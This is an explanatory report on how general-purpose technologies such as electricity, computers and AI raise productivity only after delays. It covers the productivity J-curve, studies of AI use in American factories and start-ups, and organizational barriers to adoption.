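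Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, looked for a productivity surge in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The strong link between electricity and long-run productivity in American factories did not appear in the other four countries. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the link was moderate at best. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, recalculated American growth with better figures for workers' education. They estimated that total factor productivity in the private economy grew 1.3 percent a year from 1899 to 1941, down from an older estimate of 1.7 percent. A few "great inventions," including electricity, accounted for just under 40 percent of that growth. They reject the idea that electricity drove the rest indirectly, and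 give more credit to an economy in which new firms and methods readily displaced old ones.

The evidence from inside factories is stronger than the evidence from national statistics. Unit drive clearly let managers rearrange production, and many of them reported large gains. It is uncertain how much of the national productivity surge this explains, or exactly how long the motor took to affect the economy.

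Researchers disagree even about how quickly other countries electrified. David and Wright argue that British factories had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, because follower countries can avoid the pioneer's mistakes. A later version of their essay, David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, extends the comparison to Japan. Ristuccia and Solomou instead measured electricity used per worker and found that the follower countries in the mid-1930s were about where the United States had been in 1920. They suggest that both accounts could be right if Britain and Japan had spread electricity widely but used less of it per worker.

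### Computers on unchanged desks

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* recounts how the remark became one of the leading puzzles in economics. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) assesses several answers. One is that computers were not really everywhere, because they made up a small share of the capital stock. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and office machines provided under 2 percent of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and about 14 percent in 1990. By that measure, computers had spread through the economy by the late 1980s about as far as electrification had spread through American factories by around 1900.

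Firms also tended to add computers to the work they already did. Many kept their mainframe, the large central machine that held the company's records, and used personal computers largely as screens for it. Staff produced more and better-looking reports, but work moved between departments much as before. David and Wright observe that firms usually began with whatever was easiest to organize. They compare this to group drive, which added motors to a factory without removing the shafts. Some real gains did not appear in measured output, such as the convenience of booking a flight by telephone at any hour.

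US output per hour then grew a percentage point a year faster in 1995–98 than in 1990–95, according to David (2001). The timing fits a long wait followed by a payoff, but in 2000 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, judged that the pattern applied mainly to the United States. Firms elsewhere could buy the same computers, so the machines alone can't explain the faster growth.

In a 2002 *Quarterly Journal of Economics* study of large American firms, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that computers, reorganized work and new products were complements, meaning that each added more to output where the others were present. The reorganized firms gave more decisions to teams and individual employees. Good managers may both buy computers and organize work well, so the study can't fully separate the effect of reorganizing from the effect of good management. Still,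 the finding fits the factory evidence and helps explain why two firms with the same equipment could get different results.

### One company, one task, most of a century

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, examines how the American telephone company AT&T replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Inventors had devised mechanical switching by the end of the 1880s, but AT&T didn't begin to introduce it until the late 1910s and didn't finish until the late 1970s. Slow average adoption across many firms may simply reflect some that have never heard of a technology or can't afford it, but AT&T knew about mechanical switching and could afford it.

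Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and connecting calls was only part of their job. A caller could give an operator a name or a badly remembered number, and she could work out whom to connect. She also recorded calls for billing and dealt with faults. An automatic exchange needed telephones with dials, numbers in a standard form, customers who knew how to dial, and another way to record charges. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the operators as the center of a production system that had grown up around them. AT&T had to adapt the switches and the company to each other before it could automate on a large scale.

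The size of a city's telephone network also mattered. A network of 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and one of 10,000 has almost 50 million. Connecting calls by hand became harder and more expensive as a network grew, so mechanical switching saved money in large cities first. In a small town, a few operators could remain the cheaper choice for decades. AT&T's long delay was therefore partly a series of sensible local decisions, like those of the owners who kept their shafts. Someone who knew only that the switch worked could not have predicted whether Chicago or a village would adopt it first.

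### Are these cases typical?

Some technologies have taken much longer to spread than others. Ristuccia and Solomou note that steam engines took more than 150 years to come into general use after Thomas Newcomen's machine of 1712. In 1870, coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacturing still used two-thirds of Britain's steam power. Electricity spread through American factories in less than a third of the time steam took to come into general use.

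*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, a 2010 article by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. It estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, with large differences between technologies and between countries. The shorter lags for newer technologies are a good reason not to assume AI will take forty years because the electric motor did. But a technology reaches a country well before organizations redesign their work around it, and earlier adoption need not lead to intensive use sooner. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, while falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

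Historians mostly write about technologies that mattered in the end, so we can't learn from their cases how often an impressive machine leads nowhere. The word processor of the 1970s, a computer built only for producing documents, is an exception. Many offices that typed contracts and insurance forms all day bought one. Personal computers displaced it within a few years in the mid-1980s, because its makers sold only their own software and customers needed more than that software could do. Someone who watched a demonstration in 1980 could have correctly predicted that offices would stop using typewriters but still have expected the wrong machine to replace them.

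Selection can also make lags look longer than they usually are. A tool that fits into existing work and produces gains within a year is less likely to become a famous case, because economists have no puzzle to explain. Researchers also disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Ristuccia and Solomou report that Alexander Field compared eleven lists of them and found only steam, electricity and information technology on every list. Petralia (2018) calls the evidence inconclusive, because either no technology meets the theory's criteria or researchers are measuring them badly. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares the electrical and computer eras and finds both similarities and differences.

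With so few cases, a forecaster can't calculate a reliable average lag, let alone the odds of an unusually short one. In 1999, when it was still in doubt whether computers would raise productivity, David and Wright thought the history of the dynamo made it too early to be disappointed in computers. But they refused to infer from that history that productivity had to surge, or when it would.

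## How does the productivity J-curve work?

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives a formula for part of a pattern that economists had seen in the history of the dynamo but could not calculate from it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a general-purpose technology leads firms to build a lot of intangible capital, most of which official statistics miss. Measured TFP growth is therefore too low while firms are building this capital quickly, and too high later, when the uncounted capital helps produce goods that statisticians do count.

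A plot of the error over time dips and then rises, a little like the letter J. The economist Larry Summers noted that this resembles an older J-curve in trade. When a currency loses value, imports cost more and the trade balance worsens at first, then improves as buyers switch to domestic goods.

### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose a firm of 100 people sells $10 million of services a year, or $100,000 per person. It acquires a new technology and moves 10 people off their usual work for two years to rewrite procedures, retrain colleagues and link records. This work is worth the $1 million a year they would otherwise have produced. When they finish, they go back to serving customers, and the new way of working adds $500,000 a year to sales for five years before it goes out of date. For simplicity, the example leaves out the price of the technology and the firm's other equipment.

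| Year | People serving customers | Measured output ($ million) | Uncounted investment ($ million) | True output ($ million) | Measured TFP (year 1 = 100) | True TFP (year 1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 to 8 (each year) | 100 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 105 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |

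In years 2 and 3, statisticians see the same 100 people producing 10 percent less. They don't count the new procedures and training, which the firm also produced. From year 4, they see the same people producing 5 percent more than in year 1 and attribute the gain to higher productivity. But the additional $500,000 comes from an extra input, the redesign the firm paid for earlier, and true TFP is 100 in every year.

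The redesign was still worthwhile. The firm gave up $2 million of sales and got back $2.5 million, a return of between 6 and 7 percent a year, similar to that on a sensible purchase of machinery. If the technology also let the firm produce more from the same inputs, true TFP would rise, and the J-shaped error would be added to that rise.

In year 3, measured TFP is still 10 percent too low, but its growth since year 2 is correctly measured as zero. A constant amount of uncounted investment distorts the level of measured productivity but not its growth rate. Measured growth is wrong in year 2, when the investment starts, and in year 4, when it stops and the payoff begins.

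### The equation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues start from the standard calculation of TFP growth. They add uncounted investment to output and the uncounted capital stock to inputs, then compare the two growth rates. In simpler symbols than theirs, the error is

Δ = η(g − i) + (1 − η)su

The values below are invented, to show the equation at two moments in the spread of a technology.

| Symbol | Meaning | Early | Later |
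|---|---|---|---|
| η | Uncounted investment as a share of true output | 4% | 4% |
| g | Measured TFP growth per year | 1% | 1% |
| i | Growth of uncounted investment per year | 30% | 2% |
| s | Income earned by the uncounted stock, as a share of measured output | 2% | 5% |
| u | Growth of the uncounted stock per year | 30% | 5% |
| Δ | Measured minus true TFP growth | −0.58 points | +0.20 points |

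The first term, η(g − i), reflects the output that statisticians miss and is negative when uncounted investment grows faster than measured TFP. The second term, (1 − η)su, reflects the input they miss and is positive when the uncounted stock is growing. In the early column the terms are −1.16 and +0.58, so the missing output dominates and measured growth is too low. In the later column they are −0.04 and +0.24. The missing input now dominates because investment has leveled off while firms have a large stock in use.

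Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that the terms dominate in this order because firms have to build a new kind of capital before they can use it. The algebra alone doesn't require that order. Once investment and the stock grow at similar, steady rates, the error in measured growth nearly disappears.

Statisticians seldom observe what capital earns. They usually assume that all income not paid to labor goes to the capital they have counted, so they also credit that capital with the earnings of hidden capital. To correct for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that hidden capital grows at the same rate as ordinary capital, *k*. True TFP growth is then (1 − η)g + η(i − k), which exceeds the measured rate, g, only if the growth rate of hidden investment, i, exceeds k by more than g.

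### Hidden capital and share prices

The formula includes investment that nobody records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. Suppose a company owns $1 million of computers and has spent another $1 million teaching its staff to use them. Its balance sheet lists only the computers, but a buyer would pay for both, so the company should be worth $2 million. Economists call the ratio of market value to recorded assets Tobin's q. Here it is 2, which implies a dollar of hidden capital for each recorded dollar.

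Real companies own many kinds of assets, so the researchers used regressions to estimate how much market value goes with an extra dollar of each kind. Their data covered US listed companies from 1962 to 2017, with 268,687 yearly observations. A dollar of ordinary assets went with almost exactly $1 of market value. A dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) went with $2.16 to $2.84, depending on the specification. The R&D figure fell to between $1.51 and $1.95 when they also included accumulated selling and administrative spending, some of which builds up the organization. Very roughly, each dollar of R&D came with a dollar of hidden capital.

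"The Productivity J-Curve" uses a multiplier from earlier research for computers and software because comparable company data were not available. A 2002 study that Brynjolfsson co-wrote had estimated that each $1 of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. The paper uses a multiplier of 10, meaning $9 of hidden capital for every dollar counted, and also tests multipliers of 5, 3 and 2. Its best-known results therefore depend on an assumed number, and a multiplier of 2 would imply only a ninth as much hidden capital.

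### A higher level and a bigger slowdown

With the multiplier of 10, adjusted US TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the difference, with a correction that had reached 12.4 percent by the beginning of 2017, compared with 3.2 percent for hardware at the end of 2016. The correction for R&D was slightly negative, at −1.6 percent in 2017, even though R&D involves a lot of hidden capital. Companies had invested in it at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the missing output and the missing input roughly canceled out.

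These corrections add trillions of dollars of uncounted capital, but they don't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–17, a drop of 1.23 points. Adjusted growth fell from 2.20 to 0.71 percent, a drop of 1.49 points. The official figures understated growth in both periods, but by more in the first, so the correction makes the slowdown larger. Syverson (2022) points out in a set of slides, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error changes in the right direction at around the right date.

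Commentators often reach for the J-curve when productivity figures disappoint. In its authors' own main application, the correction made the disappointment larger.

### What they found for AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether investment in AI was already holding down measured growth. US GDP grew 0.55 points a year more slowly in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, and 0.55 percent of GDP in 2017 was $107 billion. They used an estimate that companies invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016. Hidden investment would total $107 billion if each dollar of AI investment came with another $2.70 to $4.10, which they considered plausible given the multipliers for computers. But companies had invested far less in AI a few years earlier, so it could hardly explain a slowdown already well under way. They judged the effects small but growing. In a similar rough estimate for Australia, Syverson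 later found that true GDP in 2022 was about 0.4 percent higher than the official figure if each dollar of AI investment came with $5 of hidden investment.

The American calculation overstates how much AI reduced measured growth, even for 2017. As year 3 of the example shows, a steady $107 billion a year of hidden investment would lower measured GDP but not its growth. Hidden investment would have to rise by roughly another $107 billion every year to keep taking 0.55 points off growth.

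### Uncounted investment and real loss

People use the term "J-curve" for two different things. In his slides, Syverson calls it a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon", meaning that the firm's true output does not fall but the statistics are wrong. Others use it for a real loss, in which a firm temporarily produces less because staff make mistakes with the new system or old and new procedures conflict.

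Suppose that in years 2 and 3 the 90 people still serving customers lose 5 percent of their time to confusion over the new procedures. Measured output falls to $8.55 million. Adding the $1 million of redesign work gives true output of $9.55 million. Of the $1.45 million fall in measured output, $1 million is therefore uncounted investment and $450,000 is a real loss. A firm that moved 14.5 people to redesign work and suffered no confusion would also report $8.55 million. Telling the two firms apart would require knowing how people spent their time.

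Even with that information, the boundary is blurry. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) treat adjustment costs as a kind of intangible capital. That makes sense if any competitor would have to go through the same confusion to reach the same way of working, because the disruption is then a necessary part of the investment. But if a badly planned roll-out caused the confusion, the $450,000 created no capital.

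The distinction also matters less to the firm's treasurer than to an economist. Even without any confusion, sales are $1 million lower in each year of redesign, and the firm still has to pay 100 salaries out of them. A firm short of cash might abandon a redesign that would have paid off.

A real dip in productivity and one caused by mismeasurement can occur together. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a study of American manufacturers, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute early losses among AI users to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)."

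### What else share prices include

A high share price may reflect pricing power rather than hidden capital. A software company with no serious competitor can charge more than one with ten, and investors will pay for those profits. The stock-market method would count all the extra value as capital that the company had built, including the part that comes from pricing power. *Rents and Intangible Capital* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2023) splits the gap between American companies' valuations and their investment into the value of intangibles, the excess profits on physical capital, and the excess profits on intangibles. Intangibles explained a significant part of the gap, particularly in fast-growing sectors. This supports the idea that hidden capital is real and large, but it also means that hidden capital doesn't account for the whole gap.

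Investors can also be wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that markets price companies correctly on average, yet their own estimates of what a dollar of R&D is worth vary considerably from year to year. This assumption is awkward for AI. If investors expect AI to transform business, shares in companies that invest in it go up, and the method produces a high estimate of those companies' hidden capital. That estimate then partly measures the same expectation that someone might want to use it to test. The researchers also suggest using the method to identify general-purpose technologies, because such technologies should generate substantial hidden capital. A technology might pass that test during a stock-market boom and fail it after a crash.

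A recent extension of this research shows that the estimates depend heavily on judgment. In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) studied listed companies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. They found that official figures understated US TFP growth by as much as 1.6 points in 2019, mostly because of software, and by much less in the other four countries. The largest US measurement error they found for software alone was 1.4 points, twice the largest that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found for the years after 2006.

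Bounfour and colleagues estimated each company's software partly from the average for its industry. Some estimates came out below 1, which would literally mean that investors valued a dollar of software or R&D at less than a dollar. The researchers treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. Because estimates above 1 counted as hidden capital, this replacement could only raise the total. They report that setting the low values to exactly 1, which implies no hidden capital, leaves their conclusions unchanged. The contrast between the United States and the other countries is therefore probably more reliable than the size of any one country's correction.

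*Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, 2025) uses Belgian tax records instead of share prices to measure spending on intangibles. Firms list their sales to each business customer in these records, so the researchers could add up what every firm bought from software companies, designers, trainers and consultants. They included the firm's own R&D, then identified surges in which a firm suddenly spent at least three times its usual amount. They compared these firms with others that had their own surge at least seven years later. Standard methods understated the investing firms' TFP by about 3 percent over seven years, and the error was largest in small and young firms.

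This is good evidence that the measurement dip exists, and it doesn't depend on investors' opinions. But it covers all intangible spending, not just spending prompted by a new technology. Except for R&D, it also misses work done by firms' own staff, such as the 10 people in the example.

### How long does the dip last?

The equation can't be used on its own to predict how long the dip will last, because the growth rates of hidden investment and of the hidden stock are inputs to it. Someone has to forecast them by other means. If the firm of 100 people had finished its redesign in six months, its dip would have lasted six months. If every new version of the technology made the firm start again, it might keep 10 people on redesign indefinitely, and its measured productivity would stay below the true level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that low interest rates could prolong the dip by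 encouraging projects that take longer to pay off. They leave the timing to future research.

Their results show how much the timing can vary, even within the computer era. For hardware, the gap between official and adjusted TFP opened in the 1990s, began to close after the dot-com crash, widened when companies resumed buying, and narrowed again from the start of the 2008 recession. For software, the gap also opened in the 1990s but was still growing in 2017. A forecaster in 1995 who understood the model perfectly would still have needed to predict two decades of corporate spending on both hardware and software.

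The J-curve model is flexible enough to fit opposite readings of the same economy. In February, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported Brynjolfsson's view that the United States was entering the curve's "harvest phase." *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more skeptical. It reports that output per hour grew about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but TFP grew only 0.07 percent after adjusting for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment.

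Growth in output per hour is weak evidence that firms are reaping the gains from earlier AI investment if total factor productivity (TFP) is barely growing. But under the J-curve model, TFP growth could also be near zero because firms are still rapidly building AI-related capital, and CSIS accepts that badly mismeasured intangibles could change its interpretation. TFP growth would also be near zero if AI were adding little. To choose between these explanations, economists would need to know how much work firms are putting into redesign and whether it succeeds.

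## Do individual firms lose ground before they gain?

The most detailed evidence on whether productivity falls when firms adopt AI comes from American factories. McElheran and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to two official surveys, covering 2017 and 2021. They matched the answers with government records of output, staff and equipment.

### American factories before ChatGPT

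The 2021 data cover about 28,500 plants, which were on average 29 years old and had about 170 employees. Plant managers reported whether they used AI in six kinds of work, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. They also reported on particular technologies, such as cameras that learn to spot defects. Only 23 percent of plants used any AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of how widely each plant used AI, and expressed differences in the index in standard deviations (SD).

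| Comparison | Who is in it | What went with 1 SD more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, adjusted for size, industry, equipment, management and other technology | About 28,500 plants | TFP 1.33 percent lower |
| Plants in 2021 that used more AI because expertise was no obstacle | About 3 percent of those plants | TFP 44 percent lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 55,000 firms | TFP about 2 percent lower |
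| Growth from 2017 to 2021 | Firms that survived to 2021 | Employment up 0.8 percent, sales 0.5 percent, output per worker 0.3 percent |

Without the adjustments in the first row, one standard deviation more AI use is associated with about 10 percent more output, mainly because large plants use more AI and would have produced more anyway. The difference nearly disappears among plants of similar size in the same industry. When the researchers also adjust for management, age and equipment, it becomes a small loss that is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold.

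Other studies have the same difficulty separating the effect of AI from the kind of firm that buys it. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites French evidence that AI users are more productive largely because firms that were already productive adopted it. Firms that developed their own AI were an exception. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of such research, lists a study of European and American firms in which AI raised output per worker by about 4 percent, mostly in large firms. That gain came from additional capital, so it doesn't contradict a fall in TFP.

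### Where the 44 percent comes from

The 1.33 percent loss may be an underestimate. If managers mostly adopt AI where they expect it to help, the heaviest users will be the plants it harms least. Assigning AI to plants at random would have avoided this problem. The researchers instead looked for an instrumental variable, something that led some plants to use more AI but had no other effect on productivity. They chose managers' answers about obstacles to using AI, particularly whether a manager reported a lack of AI expertise.

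Plants that did not report this obstacle scored 0.083 SD higher on the AI index, and their output per worker was about 6 percent lower (0.064 in logs). If AI use is the only reason for that difference, a one-SD increase in AI use lowers log output per worker by 0.064 ÷ 0.083 ≈ 0.77. The same method gives a fall of 0.587 in log TFP, which is a 44 percent loss of TFP (e^−0.587 ≈ 0.56).

This estimate applies only to marginal adopters, meaning plants that used AI heavily only because expertise was no obstacle. Plants with no use for AI don't affect the result, and neither do plants with good data and a clear use for AI, since they would have hired any experts they lacked. The marginal adopters were 60 percent less likely than the average plant to keep most of their information digitally, and about half as likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters. They probably had poor data for the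 AI to learn from and little help nearby.

Dividing by 0.083 also magnifies any error about twelvefold. If the plants that reported a lack of expertise were 1 percent more productive for some unrelated reason, the method would turn that into an apparent productivity loss from AI of about 11 percent. Such a difference is plausible because a manager who names expertise as the obstacle has probably thought seriously about using AI, whereas many of the others said that AI cost too much or that they had no use for it.

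McElheran and colleagues tested for this problem among workshops that make small custom orders and among firms with a single plant. In both groups, expertise did not affect AI use, so it should not have affected productivity either, and they found almost no effect. That makes a real loss more believable, but it can't establish that the loss was as large as 44 percent. The researchers present the figure as one piece of evidence among several, not as a definitive effect.

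Readers may also see this loss reported as "over 60 percentage points." McElheran and colleagues described the same 0.587 that way in an April 2025 draft, and MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeated it. By July, McElheran and colleagues had converted the logarithm correctly and reported a loss of 44 percent from the same data and estimate.

Using the same instrument, the researchers also estimated that AI use increased stocks of half-finished goods, led plants to install more robots and reduced the number of workers. American manufacturers have spent decades learning to keep those stocks low, so a buildup suggests that the steps of production are no longer well coordinated. Errors in the productivity statistics would not easily explain the buildup, so at least part of the productivity loss was probably real.

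### How much did firms win back?

Firms that used AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years, but the gains in the table are much smaller than the earlier losses. Among the same group of firms, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.6 percent lower sales between 2012 and 2017, and with 0.5 percent higher sales growth between 2017 and 2021. The comparison is rough because the two calculations adjust for different things, but it suggests that the average AI user had recovered less than a fifth of its loss by 2021.

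Young firms did better. The study's introduction reports that output per worker grew about 2 percent faster at young plants, but the figure comes from the data on firms and describes a very young one. The estimates imply a gain of 2 percent for a firm in its first year, 0.8 percent at ten years, 0.3 percent at 25, and nothing at about 46. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets also had a smaller initial loss. The loss was less than half as large when a firm stressed that strategy by one standard deviation more.

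In the 2021 data, plants at least 25 years old account for most or all of the loss. The estimated effect on TFP at younger plants was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. McElheran and colleagues trace part of the difference to structured management practices, such as setting production targets, tracking performance and reviewing the results with staff. Older plants that adopted AI dropped many of these practices, especially those involving ordinary workers. In one car factory they describe, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that managers could fix them for everyone. A machine-monitoring system may make the whiteboards look unnecessary, but workers notice things that no sensor records. The insurer's fraud team relied on its adjusters in much the same way.

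The researchers attribute roughly half of the TFP loss at older plants to dropping these practices. They estimated this effect indirectly, multiplying the decline in management practices by an estimate of what such practices are worth, taken from an experiment in Indian factories. This gave a TFP loss of 32 percent, which they compared with a total loss of 68 percent. But percentage losses don't add up. The remaining causes would reduce TFP by 52 percent on their own, and 32 and 52 come to 84, not 68. Logarithms do add up, and on that scale the lost practices account for about 35 percent of the fall. The "roughly one-third" in the April draft, which McElheran and colleagues also gave in their Census Bureau abstract, was therefore the better summary.

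A loss at one plant may also overstate the loss to its owner. Output per worker was about 40 percent higher at plants that did not use AI but belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere. This estimate relies on the same instrument as the 44 percent estimate, so its size is just as doubtful, but one factory's loss may well come from learning something that the others then use.

The data don't show how long a dip lasts, because the surveys did not ask when a plant began using AI and the performance records end in 2022. The growth figures leave out firms that closed, including any that closed because an AI project went badly, so they probably make the recovery look better than it was. The AI studied also predates ChatGPT. Unlike a defect-spotting camera, which needs training on a plant's own products, a language model can draft a letter on the first day of use. The initial loss might be smaller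 with today's systems, at least while staff use them as assistants without changing the production process.

### Why refuse a proven improvement?

Factory managers who expected a loss would have had good reason to wait. But some firms also turn down improvements that are cheap, simple and almost certain to be profitable. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, studied one such improvement among the soccer-ball makers of Sialkot, Pakistan, who produce about 30 million balls a year.

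A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a worker cuts from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, leave gaps when packed together, so cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent of each sheet they cut into pentagons. One of the researchers saw a better pattern in an online video and helped design a die that used it. The new die cut about 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of 250, which reduced the cost of material per pentagon by almost 7 percent. Pentagons use a third of the material, and material makes up about 45 percent of the cost of a ball, so the die reduced the cost of a ball by about 1 percent (0.068 × 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 0.01). That would have raised the median firm's profit by about a tenth. A firm given the die for free would typically have recovered its other set-up costs in 22 days.

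In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and demonstrated it. They expected it to spread so fast that they planned to study how other firms copied it. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it for more than 1,000 balls.

Owners who had not adopted the die most often blamed resistance from their employees. More than 90 percent of firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning. Suppose a cutter who earns $150 a month works 20 percent more slowly for the first month. He loses $30 and gains nothing from the leather he saves. The median firm would save about $413 a month, so it could easily make up his loss. But the owner has to ask someone whether the die is any good, and the cutter knows best. Under a fixed piece rate, the cutter is better off telling the owner that it doesn't work. One large firm,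 which paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus, bought 40 dies without having received a free one.

Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second experiment. They reminded one group of owners about the die and offered to demonstrate it again. For another group, they also explained the conflict over pay and offered $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer at each firm if they could show the owner that they had mastered the method. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms offered the bonus had adopted it, and none of the 13 in the other group had. If the bonus offer had made no difference, all five adopters would have been in the bonus group by chance only about one time in fifty.

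The sample is small, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the money from that of the explanation that came with it. But the bonus probably did not work just by covering the cost of switching. The two payments totaled $270, less than the median firm would have saved in a month, so an owner who believed in the die would not have needed them. It is less clear why owners had not offered such a bonus themselves. They may not have thought of it, or they may have expected that changing how workers were paid would cause too much trouble for a 1 percent saving.

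Workers have more to fear from AI than from the die, which slowed cutters but did not put their jobs at risk. The insurer's managers need the adjusters to tell them whether the system's drafts are any good. An adjuster who expects a successful trial to cost her job has a reason to judge the drafts harshly, and a bonus of one month's pay would hardly change her mind. Managers might get more honest answers by promising to keep the staff, but they would give up some of the savings they wanted from AI.

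### Remote work as preparation for AI

Some firms had already made changes that would help them use AI, without having AI in mind. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021, American factories that used cloud computing and predictive software were more likely to use AI. Factories with older on-site computers were no more likely to use it, and neither were those that had been more productive beforehand.

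Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested whether the shift to remote work during the pandemic led firms to adopt generative AI faster. He used American job advertisements, which often state whether a job is remote and whether it involves AI tools. Well-run firms might be better at adopting both remote work and AI, so he focused on firms under pressure to offer remote work because they competed for staff with others that did. Firms whose share of jobs advertised as remote was 10 percentage points higher in 2021–22 mentioned generative AI in 0.4 percentage points more of their advertisements in 2023–24. When he compared occupations within the same firm, the difference was 0.7 points.

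Part of Schubert's explanation is that remote work forced firms to put their records online, secure them and hire technical staff and managers, all of which later helped with AI. But the effect was stronger in firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert suggests that remote work had gone badly for these firms and they turned to AI to escape its drawbacks. Both explanations are plausible, which makes a firm's history with remote work harder to use for prediction, because either success or failure could lead it to AI. Job advertisements are also only a proxy for AI use, and they can't show whether AI made a firm more productive.

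### Teaching start-ups where AI fits

A field experiment tested more directly whether knowing how to reorganize around AI improves a firm's results. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 start-ups in a training program in the fall of 2025. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that all of them received advanced AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice.

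The start-ups that studied the cases found 44 percent more uses for AI than the comparison group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, yet they sought 39.5 percent less outside investment and no more labor. One company built a chain of AI steps to classify work, check it against rules and price bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the program without hiring any technical staff.

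The revenue result is a poor guide to the typical start-up, because the largest gains came in the top tenth. If nine out of ten firms stay at $10,000 and the last rises from $10,000 to $100,000, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its starting level. Buteau also notes in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue at the start.

The groups differed in more than the case studies. The experiment's public registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, describes workshops that explicitly encouraged founders to use AI throughout the firm and build it into their products. That encouragement may explain part of the difference between the groups, but better models can't, because both groups had the same AI tools.

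This experiment supports both the view that gains from AI are delayed and the view that they can come quickly. Access and technical skill were not enough for firms to find the best uses of AI, which helps explain why a capability can go unused. Yet the missing knowledge was easy to provide, and some firms benefited from it within weeks, with no sign of an initial loss in the reported results. Other firms can copy a good example much faster than each could discover it alone.

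It is uncertain whether large companies could do the same. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the median start-up had a team of four, so its founders could quickly change everyone's job. They had few old routines to lose and no cutters to win over. Kim and Koning (2026) find in *AI-Native Firms* that start-ups expand without large teams mainly by building AI into what they sell, rather than by adding tools to existing work. An industry might therefore change through new firms that take customers from old ones, much as electric drive spread more easily in new factories than in those that already had shafts and belts. The timing would then depend on how quickly new firms could grow and old ones reorganized.

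## Why have armed forces owned new weapons for years before changing how they fought?

A navy doesn't lose customers to start-ups, and it may go twenty years without a battle that shows whether its methods work. In peacetime it has to judge a new weapon by tests and exercises, and someone has to write the rules for those. To use the weapon fully, it must also change its doctrine, the agreed principles for how its units fight. These principles shape its training, structure and purchases.

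### The sinking of the Ostfriesland

On July 21, 1921, American army aircraft under Brigadier General Billy Mitchell sank a captured German battleship, the Ostfriesland, off Virginia. The ship had taken 18 hits at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, struck a mine on the way home and returned to service two months later (Orr, 2021, *100 Years Later*). Many naval officers expected it to survive. More than 300 observers watched it sink 22 minutes after the first of the heaviest bombs fell.

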